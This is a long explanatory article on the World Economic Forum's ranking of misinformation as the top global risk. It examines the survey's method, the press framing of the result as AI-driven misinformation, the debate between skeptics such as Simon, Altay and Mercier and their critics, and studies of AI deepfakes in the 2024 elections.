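# The World Economic Forum's ranking of misinformation as the top global risk, and its critics

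## How a survey made misinformation the top global risk

The World Economic Forum, an organisation based near Geneva, brings business leaders, politicians and academics together every January in the Swiss town of Davos. Before the meeting it publishes the Global Risks Report, which first appeared in 2006 and is now produced with the insurer Zurich and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The report includes a ranking of global risks based on the Global Risks Perception Survey, a yearly poll of people in the Forum's networks. In January 2024, "misinformation and disinformation" came first in the ranking of risks expected over the next two years. It came first again in 2025 and second in 2026. Much of the press took the 2024 result to be about misinformation made with artificial intelligence, in a year when many large countries were about to vote. Several researchers, including Felix Simon,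 Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, had already argued that such fears were overblown.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The Forum treats the two as a single risk. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. One example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

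### The respondents

According to an appendix in *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the World Economic Forum received 1,852 responses between 4 September and 9 October 2023 and kept 1,490. It discarded blank forms, duplicates and any completed in under two minutes, a low threshold for a questionnaire with 68 severity ratings (34 risks, each over two periods). Respondents could also skip most of the questions. Only 1,312 rated the severity of at least one risk, so the ranking is based on at most that many people's answers.

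Of the 1,490 respondents, 48% worked in the private sector, 19% in academia, 12% in government, 10% in civil society and 9% in international organisations. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America. The Forum calls them experts, and many surely are, but it recruited them through its own networks and asked all of them to rate risks ranging from household debt to volcanoes. Few can have had special knowledge of how false information affects voters. But the large private-sector share does not explain the result, because misinformation ranked first or second in each of the five groups.

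### Three questions that readers run together

For one question, respondents picked up to five risks from a list of 20 that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Extreme weather came first with 66%. "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second with 53%, ahead of polarization with 46%. The list had no entry for other misinformation, so a respondent who worried about lying politicians or ordinary rumour had to tick the AI option or write in an answer. The 53% therefore includes people who worried about falsehood in general, not just the AI-generated kind.

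The "top global risk" headline came from a different question, in which respondents rated how severe each of 34 risks would be over the next two years and over the next ten, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). "Misinformation and disinformation" ranked first over two years and fifth over ten. Neither the name nor the definition of that entry mentioned AI. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", a separate entry whose definition names generative AI, ranked 29th over two years and sixth over ten.

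Respondents who rated misinformation as a greater risk than AI may still have worried about AI, because someone thinking of deepfakes could well have counted them under misinformation. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) raised this possibility when AI again placed low on the two-year list, at 30th. It suggested that respondents may see AI harms as distant, or may count them under more current risks such as misinformation. The ratings do not distinguish between these explanations.

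A third set of figures comes from a separate poll. Between April and August 2023, the World Economic Forum asked over 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies to choose, from 36 risks, the five most likely to threaten their own country over the next two years. The 2024 report mapped the results for places with upcoming elections, where misinformation ranked 1st in India, 6th in the United States, 8th in the European Union, 11th in both the United Kingdom and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. Across all 113 economies, misinformation reached the top five in only seven (India, El Salvador, Czechia, Ireland, Pakistan, Romania and Saudi Arabia), while an economic downturn did so in 102. The polls' samples and questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but business leaders thinking about their own country evidently worried more about recession, inflation and finding workers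 than about misinformation.

### What a score of 4.7 means

The two-year list ranks risks by severity score, the simple average of their ratings. The Forum published the full distribution of ratings for a few risks, so anyone can recalculate their scores. Here are the shares of each rating for misinformation and for interstate armed conflict, which ranked fifth.

| Rating | Misinformation and disinformation | Interstate armed conflict |
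| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (high) | 16% | 8% |
| 6 | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 4 | 21% | 24% |
| 3 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 1 (low) | 1% | 3% |
| Severity score | 4.7 | 4.2 |

For misinformation, multiplying each rating by its share and adding the results gives 112 + 90 + 115 + 84 + 48 + 14 + 1 = 464. The shares add up to 99 because of rounding, so the average rating is 464 ÷ 99, or about 4.7. For armed conflict, the sum is 56 + 78 + 100 + 96 + 57 + 24 + 3 = 414, and the average is 414 ÷ 99, or about 4.2.

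Half a point on a seven-point scale separates first place from fifth. Economic downturn, in ninth place, scored 4.1. If roughly 1,300 people rated each risk, a gap of half a point is far larger than chance would produce, so these respondents did rate misinformation as worse than war between states. But they disagreed a good deal. About 31% gave misinformation a 6 or a 7, and 45% gave it a 4 or lower.

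Respondents rated the impact of each risk and did not have to estimate its probability, so they could give a high score to something they thought would be terrible but was unlikely to happen. In practice, the scores probably reflect both impact and probability, in proportions that vary from one respondent to the next. "Biological, chemical or nuclear hazards" ranked 31st over two years, far below inflation, which is hard to explain if people were rating impact alone.

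The survey's definition of misinformation also assumes that falsehoods shift public opinion on a large scale, which is the main thing skeptics dispute. The World Economic Forum defined the risk as persistent false information, deliberate or not, that reaches a wide public through the media and shifts opinion "in a significant way", so that people come to distrust facts and authority. Respondents who followed this definition were rating how bad that effect would be, so a high score is no evidence that it occurs. Other entries also assume that the bad event occurs (an "economic downturn" is by definition a downturn), but nobody doubts that recessions happen.

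### From 16th place to first

Misinformation ranked 16th on the two-year list in the 2023 report, when the top risk was the cost-of-living crisis (World Economic Forum, *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, 2026). Its rise of fifteen places in one year may reflect a surge of alarm, but ranks and scores can move separately. An endnote to the 2024 report shows that scores fell across the board. The average for the top ten fell from 5.2 to 4.3, and the top score, now held by misinformation, fell from 5.5 to 4.7, which was below the previous year's top-ten average.

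The World Economic Forum also changed the list of risks between surveys. It added seven, including censorship and the erosion of human rights. It separated AI from other frontier technologies, and extreme weather from other natural disasters. It removed three entries about failures of governance, two of them on climate policy. The cost-of-living crisis was no longer listed by name among the 34 risks, and the nearest equivalent, inflation, ranked seventh. Removing highly rated risks could have raised misinformation by a few places, but hardly by fifteen, and adding new ones could only have pushed it down.

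In the same revision, the Forum moved misinformation from the societal to the technological category. The move could not by itself have changed the score, because the category is not used to calculate the average. But it placed misinformation beside AI and cyberattacks in the Forum's charts, which made it easier to present the result as a story about technology.

Events outside the questionnaire probably did more to raise misinformation's ranking. The 2023 report came out weeks after the release of ChatGPT. By the next poll, respondents had seen nine months of news about generative AI, and a chart in Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) shows press use of the term rising steeply after 2022. A year with many elections was also approaching. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* directly linked the new first place to the spread and possible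 misuse of generative AI.

If the news influences the ratings, they partly reflect what people have recently been reading about. The World Economic Forum (2024) raised this possibility itself in an article comparing perceptions with data. Infectious disease had ranked sixth two years earlier, when the pandemic was fresh in people's minds, but had since dropped to 23rd in the two-year outlook and 19th in the ten-year outlook. The Forum asked whether epidemics had become less likely or whether recency had biased people's judgement.

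### The danger as the Forum described it

Forum staff explained the ranking in a section of the 2024 report called "False information", drawing on the survey and on outside experts. The section contains most of the report's discussion of AI and misinformation. The staff argued that easy-to-use AI models had removed the need for specialist skill, so many more people could clone a voice or build a counterfeit website. The Forum expected misinformation campaigns to become more personal, to target groups such as minority communities, and to spread through private messaging services such as WhatsApp, where outsiders have trouble tracking them. It doubted that social media companies could cope with many campaigns at once, or that regulators would keep pace. It thought labels would help only so far, because a video can stir people up even when it is marked as fabricated.

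Close to three billion people would be able to vote in elections over the next two years, in countries including India, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Forum worried most that if enough people believed falsehoods had decided a result, they might refuse to accept the new government as legitimate, and protests, violence or terrorism could follow. The most extreme outcomes it mentioned were internal conflict and state collapse. It added that a campaign might not need a convincing fake, since suggesting that something genuine is fabricated may be enough among people who already distrust the media and the government.

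Polarization makes all of this worse, because divided publics more readily believe whatever confirms their views. The survey did provide data on this connection. Each respondent saw ten randomly chosen risks and, for each, named up to five others it would trigger. The link between misinformation and societal polarization was the strongest.

The Forum's account ends with the risk that governments will respond to misinformation too slowly, letting falsehoods spread, or too eagerly, gaining the power to decide what is true. The Forum noted that Belarus and Nicaragua had already imprisoned people for what they wrote online, and that people in Myanmar and Iran had died because of such speech. Coverage of the ranking tends to omit this part, although the Forum gave it nearly as much space as the threat to elections.

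The Forum hedged most of the important steps in the section with "could" or "may", though it stated as fact that recent technology had increased the "volume, reach and efficacy" of falsified information. The increase in volume is easy to accept, but the Forum did not support the claim about efficacy with an estimate of how many voters see such material or how many change their minds because of it.

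### The rankings of 2025 and 2026

Misinformation stayed first on the two-year list in 2025, when the Forum polled a smaller group of just over 900 people. On the ten-year list it came fifth, behind four environmental risks, according to *Environmental Risks Dominate Ten-Year Horizon*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). For 2025 itself, 23% of respondents chose armed conflict, more than any other risk, as Davis reported for the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry.

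In the 2026 report, "geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rival countries, rose eight places to first on the two-year list, and misinformation fell to second. The World Economic Forum attributed the change to a year of uncertainty over trade policy. Respondents still appeared to worry about misinformation, which edged up to fourth on the ten-year list, and younger respondents still rated it above geoeconomic confrontation over two years. *These are the top 10 risks in 2026*, by Elsner, the head of the Forum's risk programme, also singled it out as a short-term concern that respondents expect to be severe in the long run too.

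For 2026 itself, misinformation ranked fifth, chosen by 7% of respondents. The figure was 53% two years earlier, but the two can't be compared because the question changed. In the 2024 report, respondents could pick up to five risks from a list of 20. The method appendix to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* explains that since 2025 they have picked one from the same 33 risks that they rate for severity. The change also removed the "AI-generated" entry, so the only question that had linked misinformation to AI by name no longer does.

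### How the result became a warning about AI

On the day the 2024 report came out, the Associated Press ran a story by Chan (2024) headlined *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*. China Daily's *WEF highlights misinformation threat* also called misinformation "driven by artificial intelligence" the biggest short-term risk. This description was still in use in September 2024, when Iyer (2024) opened *Researchers Assess Origins of Public Concerns About AI*, an article for Tech Policy Press, by writing that the Forum had identified AI-powered misinformation as the biggest short-term risk facing society.

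Each of these versions combines the adjective from one question with the rank from another. "AI-generated" misinformation ranked second on the list for 2024, while the misinformation entry that ranked first on the other question did not mention AI. The Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse*, a briefing on AI and disinformation, correctly reports that AI-generated misinformation ranked second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024.

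Journalists had some excuse for linking the top risk to AI, because the Forum's own press release had done so. The headline and summary of the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) described the risk as misinformation and disinformation, but the text below referred to "AI-driven misinformation and disinformation".

Skeptics have also been imprecise about the survey. In the introduction to *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay write that leading voices listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", together with misinformation, as potentially severe over the next two years in both the 2024 and 2025 reports. In 2024, adverse AI outcomes ranked 29th out of 34 risks. The mistake makes the elite alarm about AI that they criticise look better documented than it was, but their argument about persuasion doesn't depend on it.

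### Past rankings against events

People connected with the report have defended its record. Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* cites the 2007 edition, which listed a collapse in asset prices among its top five risks a year before the financial crisis. That forecast was right, but the article's other examples need a more generous reading, such as counting today's data breaches as the "breakdown of critical information infrastructure" on the 2007 list. A long list of risks published every year will also include some that occur.

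Two studies have tested the Forum's risk assessments more systematically and reached different conclusions. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) used the Forum's expert assessments to build a model in which one risk can trigger others, then fitted the model to historical data on which risks had occurred. The assessments gave a nearly perfect forecast of how often each risk occurred overall, but they could not separate risks that arise on their own from those that other risks trigger. Some of the close match must come from fitting the model to the historical data. *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases* compares the likelihoods in the reports from 2006 to 2024 with historical shocks and finds "consistent misalignment across most risk categories".

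Both studies tested estimates of how likely risks were. The 2024 two-year list contains only severity ratings, so it cannot be checked in the same way. Even if that year's elections had been calm, a respondent who gave misinformation a 7 could still say that it would have been a disaster if it had struck.

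## Why Simon, Altay and Mercier called the fear overblown, and the replies

Felix Simon studies AI and news at Oxford, Sacha Altay is an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich, and Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist in Paris. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, they examined predictions that generative AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to each reader. They accepted that the technology could do much of this, but doubted that it would greatly change what people see or believe.

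### More misinformation for the same readers

The prediction about quantity assumes that people would read more misinformation if there were more of it. Simon, Altay and Mercier think that demand and attention limit consumption, and that supply hardly matters. Misinformation is already plentiful and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user reads very little of it. More false articles would increase consumption only among people who want such material and can't already find it, and there are probably few of them. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference. *Don't Panic Yet*, the 2025 sequel by Simon and Altay, acknowledges that AI content could have more impact on topics where little other information circulates.

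In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues collected estimates of how much online misinformation people see. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. Across the United States, Britain, France and Germany, they made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic from 2017 to 2021. During the 2016 campaign and just after it, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the election, but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

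Budak and colleagues admit that these measurements are rough. Most of the studies classify whole websites rather than single articles, so they count true stories on untrustworthy sites as misinformation and miss the false ones that reliable sites sometimes publish. Most of the studies also lack data on what people see inside phone apps.

Sander van der Linden, a social psychologist at Cambridge, debated Mercier on the Undark podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*. Neither disputes that fabricated news makes up about 1 to 5% of the news people consume, but van der Linden objects that this category is too narrow. If misinformation also includes misleading claims that contain some truth, he puts its share at perhaps 20 or 30% of what people see in their feeds, a range the podcast ties to a study of health information. He also cites estimates of up to 25% for political images on Facebook.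 These figures cover particular topics and formats, so they cannot simply replace the lower average, but they show how much the estimate depends on the definition of misinformation.

Van der Linden also suspects that total exposure is higher than anyone has measured. Nobody adds up what a person sees across several platforms, on television and in conversation, and the companies withhold much of their data. He asks why they wouldn't share it if the content were mostly accurate. Budak and colleagues also want the platforms to share more data. The missing data are a good reason to be uncertain about exposure but a weaker reason to think it is high, since a company may have other motives for keeping its data private.

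### Better fakes, and who vouches for them

Propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother with it. Cropping a photograph or recaptioning an old one is usually enough for an audience that wants support for what it already believes. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that fact-checkers struggle more with these "cheapfakes" than with deepfakes. High production quality may even be a drawback if it makes a video look less authentic.

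They also expect people to judge a video largely by its source. *Don't Panic Yet* gives the example of a poor smartphone clip shared by the BBC, which would have far more impact than a flawless one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can hardly improve the reputation of whoever posts a video, even if it improves the picture. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that propagandists have less reason to settle for crude work when a convincing deepfake takes minutes instead of days to make. Nobody yet knows whether the results will persuade more people.

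Good fakes could also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as AI fabrications. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and the Forum had warned of something similar. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge limited evidence that the tactic can work, but doubt that it depends on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. They think a denial succeeds mainly when people already trust or support the politician who makes it.

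A small German experiment gives some reason for concern. People who saw a deepfake found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. As *Don't Panic Yet* points out, the participants saw only one short video and the researchers did not follow them up, so the effect may have faded quickly. The skeptics' case is weaker here than on quantity because it relies on a few studies and the observation that photographs kept their credibility after Photoshop.

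### The break-even ratio

AI can also make reliable news more appealing, for instance by helping journalists. Because people read so much more reliable news than misinformation, Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

Suppose someone reads 100 articles a month, of which 5 are false and 95 reliable. If AI makes the reliable ones 10% more appealing, the person reads 9.5 more of them. For false articles to gain the same 9.5, their appeal must rise by 190%, or 19 times as much. If only 1 article in 100 is false, the 99 reliable ones gain 9.9, and the false one needs a rise of 990%, or 99 times as much. In general, if false articles make up a share *s* of what people read, their appeal must rise (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* times as much as that of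 reliable articles to match their gain. This ratio is much lower under van der Linden's wider estimates.

| Share of reading that is false or misleading | Break-even ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The last row matters because averages hide the heavy consumers. If someone already gets half of their news from false articles, any advantage that AI gives to misinformation pushes the false share above half.

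The ratio also depends on what "balance" means. It comes from an earlier paper, *Research note*, in which Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) simulated an information score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. On such a score, an extra true article can make up for an extra false one. The threshold is much lower for someone who cares about the proportion of false news, because that proportion rises as soon as misinformation gains more appeal than reliable news does. If false articles gain 20% and reliable ones 10%, the reader in the example reads 6 false and 104.5 reliable articles, and the false share rises from 5% to 5.4%.

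The skeptics' own point about attention makes this harder to dismiss. If the person still has time for only 100 articles, AI has replaced about 0.4 reliable articles with false ones, and the person has gained nothing in exchange. The arithmetic is therefore a better argument that the damage would be small than that there would be none.

By 2025, Simon and Altay had also stopped assuming that producers of misinformation and news organisations would benefit equally from cheap, high-quality content. In *Don't Panic Yet*, they assume that it helps producers of misinformation proportionally more, because news organisations have reputations to protect and already have money to produce good work. They still expect little effect on elections, mainly because they think people are hard to persuade.

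### Tailored messages and the record of political advertising

AI could write a different message for every voter, but Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the difficult step is reaching those voters, and that generative AI does not make this easier. The sender must still pay for advertising or win attention in some other way, and needs accurate data about each recipient.

Even when a message reaches people, targeting seems to add little to its persuasiveness. *Don't Panic Yet* cites Hackenburg and Margetts, who found that political messages written by GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Another experiment found diminishing returns from targeting on more than the first few personal attributes. Campaigns don't use all the precision they already have, and spend most of their targeted advertising money on ads that use a single criterion,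 such as gender. These studies mostly concern one-way messages, so they are weaker evidence about AI systems that can answer objections in conversation.

The wider argument is that political persuasion hardly works, whoever writes the message. The main evidence in *Don't Panic Yet* comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will contact and then compare them with the rest. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. Their own nine additional experiments on personal contact also averaged zero.

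Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month social media advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters. The campaign showed about 1.7 million of them an average of 754 ads each. They found small effects on turnout, which differed between groups of voters but were distinguishable from zero. Simon and Altay cite the study as evidence that even long exposure barely moves people. It only partly supports them, because it measured whether people voted, not whether they changed their minds about a candidate. A third experiment supports their argument better. Researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or opinions of the candidates.

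Van der Linden replied in the Undark debate that a few percentage points decide some elections, so a campaign needs to mislead only a vulnerable subgroup. The field experiments do not rule this out. If one candidate leads by half a percentage point, just over a quarter of one percent of voters switching sides would reverse the result, and an effect that small could easily fall within the margin of error around an average effect of zero.

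But the same is true of everything else that happens in a close race. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 US presidential election, and a false story would have to sway its subgroup despite all that advertising. It would also have to reach undecided voters, while most misinformation goes to committed partisans. Van der Linden has shown that small effects could matter, but not that misinformation has decided an election.

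### Why the fear spreads, and what it may cost

The skeptics argue that people are hard to persuade, and they give several reasons why so many still expect AI to persuade them. One is the "third-person effect", the well-documented tendency to think that other people are more susceptible to media influence than oneself. Another is that new technologies regularly set off panics, as radio and Photoshop did before society adapted to them. *Don't Panic Yet* adds that AI companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, that bold claims attract attention and funding, and that politicians like to be seen acting. It also acknowledges that some people are alarmed because they have watched digital technology do harm in their own countries.

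This may explain how an exaggerated fear could spread, but a justified fear could spread the same way. The better evidence that people aren't gullible is a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which Altay co-wrote. It found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that when they err, they more often disbelieve true stories than believe false ones.

In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that alarm about AI in elections draws attention away from other abuses of AI, such as fake nude images that drive women out of public life, and from older threats to elections, such as purges of voter rolls. They add that voters who keep hearing that AI manipulates elections may stop trusting honest results.

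Alarm can also lead to the kind of repressive laws that the Forum had warned about. *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), a commentary in the journal that published the 2023 paper, reports that governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016. Not all of those laws were responses to AI.

If media messages have little effect on people, alarming news stories should also have little effect, which is a problem for the skeptics. *Don't Panic Yet* accepts this and predicts that such stories will do little damage to trust. Simon and Altay even say that, in the long run, overreacting to AI may on average do less harm than underreacting.

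### Mercier and his opponents on the ranking

In February 2024, Mercier appeared on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. The host, Rob Wiblin, mentioned the Forum's ranking in his introduction and said he thought such fears were a bit exaggerated. When they discussed AI, Mercier did not mention the survey, but he said of the worry behind it, "I don't think we should worry." He added that he knew little about language models and might be underestimating them.

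Mercier's main point was that AI lowers the cost of writing an opinion piece but not the cost of getting people to read it. Hiring a writer costs a few thousand dollars, he said, while getting more than a few hundred people to read the piece on Facebook costs a lot, and perhaps one in 100 of those who click will finish it. He thought any real gain in persuasion would come from personalisation, since a brilliant philosopher could convince more people by answering each reader's objections in person. But he did not see how anyone could do this on a large scale when people have so little time.

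Wiblin was most worried that junk content would make people give up on finding out what is true. Mercier replied that people would keep relying on newspapers and colleagues with reputations to lose. He made an exception for countries whose governments suppress independent media, where trusted sources may not survive.

Other researchers used the ranking to argue for urgent action. Three weeks after it came out, Lewandowsky, van der Linden and Norman (2024) cited it in *Disinformation Is the Real Threat to Democracy and Public Health* and wrote that the Forum's report made clear that the time to prepare was now. The ranking is weak support because it records opinions, and some respondents had presumably read warnings by researchers such as these.

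In the Undark debate, Mercier said that work against misinformation should be nowhere near the top when governments decide where to put more effort, though he did not call it useless. Van der Linden thought this work deserved priority because misinformation worsens other problems, including wars and climate change.

### The dispute in *Nature*

Nature published both sides of the debate in its 6 June 2024 issue, in two articles about misinformation in general, not just AI-generated misinformation. Budak and colleagues argued that commentators overstate average exposure, blame algorithms for what users seek out, and mistake correlation for causation when they hold social media responsible for problems such as polarization. They wanted platforms to be accountable for exposure among the small groups who consume most misinformation, where they think the risk of harm is greatest.

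The other article was a comment by Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. They defended researchers whom critics had called unelected arbiters of truth, and argued that fighting misinformation was urgent. They attributed talk of a "moral panic" to a selective reading of the evidence.

The extremism researcher J. M. Berger (2024) pointed out that Budak and colleagues had refuted only "three very specific claims". In October, van der Linden, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2024) wrote in *Misinformation is a threat to society* that misinformation has clear and measurable effects. The same month, David Rothschild, one of Budak's co-authors, defended their review in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), saying that people who go to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up on Nazi websites. Ecker, Tay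 and colleagues (2025) then reviewed the literature in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* and rejected the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence.

Much of the disagreement about exposure is over how to define misinformation. An article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, quotes researchers from both sides. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote both of Ecker's articles, agrees that people rarely see misinformation if the term covers only fabricated news, which one study put at 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the review with Budak, objects to the wider definition because it tries to "sweep up everything into this term". More data would not settle this, because each could accept the other's figures and keep his own definition.

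The two sides contradict each other on the factual question of whether misinformation changes what people do. In the Undark debate, Mercier and van der Linden argued over Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in The Lancet, which falsely linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Mercier said vaccination in the United States had dipped slightly while some doctors believed the paper, and had not fallen at all once the media covered it widely. Van der Linden said the paper had caused a massive drop in Britain. Undark's fact-check confirmed a fall in Britain, without giving its size, and a rise in claims of vaccine injury in the United States. The case counts against any claim that misinformation never changes behaviour. But it also fits the skeptics' view that the source matters most, since few sources were more trusted than The Lancet.

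The two sides did not resolve where people's existing beliefs come from. Mercier thinks people look for falsehoods that justify what they already want or fear. Van der Linden replies that nobody is born with a stereotype or a theory about a stolen election, so earlier misinformation may be why people look for such falsehoods. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with an experiment that lasts a few weeks.

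The remaining disagreement is over how large an effect must be to matter. Ecker and colleagues conclude in the 2025 review that misinformation *can* cause harm. That could be true even if Budak and colleagues are right to conclude that average exposure is low and that nobody has shown massive harm to society.

### What the 2023 paper left out

Simon, Altay and Mercier say that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that they cannot rule out larger harms elsewhere. Budak and colleagues warn similarly about countries outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is less research and platforms may invest less in moderation. This gap in the evidence is serious because the Forum's ranking was global. *Don't Panic Yet* warns against assuming that people in poorer countries are more gullible, but acknowledges that these countries often have fewer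 institutions, such as a free press, to counter falsehoods.

The 2023 paper also set aside two issues that have become more important as more people use chatbots. The first was false answers that chatbots give by mistake. The authors thought this problem changed too quickly with each new model to assess, and they saw no clear way for such errors to spread widely. The second, which they mentioned only in a footnote, was that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, a possibility they called "entirely speculative".

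Simon and Altay returned to chatbot errors and relationships with chatbots in *Don't Panic Yet*. They reply that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and that people cope, but concede that a chatbot could do more harm if it replaced time spent with better sources. They also point out that there is little evidence of people changing their politics to match a romantic partner's, and ask why an AI companion would have more influence. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change. A partner is also rarely working for someone else, whereas a company could adjust its chatbot to favour a political side. Simon and Altay do not rule out such manipulation, but they expect that users would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a public backlash would follow.

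## AI fakes in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Much of the evidence on AI in the 2024 elections comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. In three reports that year, CETaS found few viral AI fakes in Europe and more in the United States, but no evidence that any of them had changed a result.

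### The three CETaS reports

The first CETaS report, in May 2024, covered 112 national elections and found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19. According to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), the 112 were elections held since January 2023 "or forthcoming in 2024". Some had not happened yet, so the figure of 17% probably understates the rate among completed elections. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) reported that experts had identified generative AI in nearly every national election since mid-2023. The two findings are compatible because the foundation was describing any use of the technology, while CETaS was describing only interference.

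CETaS also compared election results with polling and found no clear evidence of a significant difference, TechInformed reported. This comparison would reveal only a very large effect, because ordinary polling errors can be large. In the UK general election that July, the final polls overstated Labour's lead by seven or eight points, an error not attributed to deepfakes. The comparison would also miss the effect of a fake that had circulated for months, because it would already have moved the polls.

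The second report, in September, covered the summer's European elections. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* says CETaS confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Sam Stockwell, who led the research, described the UK work to a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*. CETaS monitored open-source literature, and the cases he cites come from news organisations such as the BBC and Channel 4 News. The counts therefore include only fakes that somebody recognised as AI and wrote about.

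CETaS wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* that most of the viral AI content in the UK came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Ordinary bots posting thousands of comments played a larger part than generative AI. CETaS also described CopyCop, a Russian-linked operation that used chatbots to rewrite real news stories to suit its aims. The articles attracted little engagement, and many still contained the operators' instructions to the chatbot.

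In November, CETaS reported "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the most common cases were smears, such as a video in which Kamala Harris appeared to make derogatory comments about Donald Trump. Others invented celebrity endorsements or imitated US news outlets.

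CETaS said that AI misinformation had not meaningfully affected the UK, French and EU election results. For the United States, it reported no conclusive evidence of an effect, because the data were insufficient, according to a Euractiv article reposted in ECCI's *Cyber security ـ AI impacted EU elections* (2024).

Stockwell gives two main reasons for the lack of effect. AI produced little misleading content compared with the false statements made by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

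The second reason rests partly on a study of how three prominent US deepfakes spread. The ten most influential accounts that shared a parody video of Harris all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures who had shared misleading content before, and none looked like a bot. The video peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. Another fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three news providers and a fact-checking organisation were among its ten most influential sharers, so reports that called it fake also helped it spread.

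These data show who shared the videos, but not who watched them or what viewers did afterwards. Musk had nearly 200 million followers, and they can't all have been committed Trump supporters. Gilbert + Tobin also mention a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The survey is weak evidence that deepfakes changed votes, because people are poor judges of what influences them and many may have meant that a fake strengthened a view they already held.

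### Other counts of election fakes

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in WIRED magazine's database of 2024 elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. A California candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 deceptive political cases worldwide.

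For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert. This supports the skeptics' point that crude methods were already good enough, though it is weaker evidence about someone who wants thousands of different fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and they judged intent and cost themselves, so they were assessing their own forecast. They acknowledge that the WIRED database may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133 entries, although it starts earlier.

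In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (2025), Wack, Walker and colleagues sorted 70 deepfakes from the US presidential election by whether they looked realistic and whether they flattered their subject. Only 11.6%, about eight cases, were both realistic and negative. 78.3% were unrealistic, including images that rallied Trump supporters with P'Nut, a pet squirrel that officials had put down. These images could stir up support or dislike even if nobody believed them, so the researchers warn against assuming that only convincing fakes matter.

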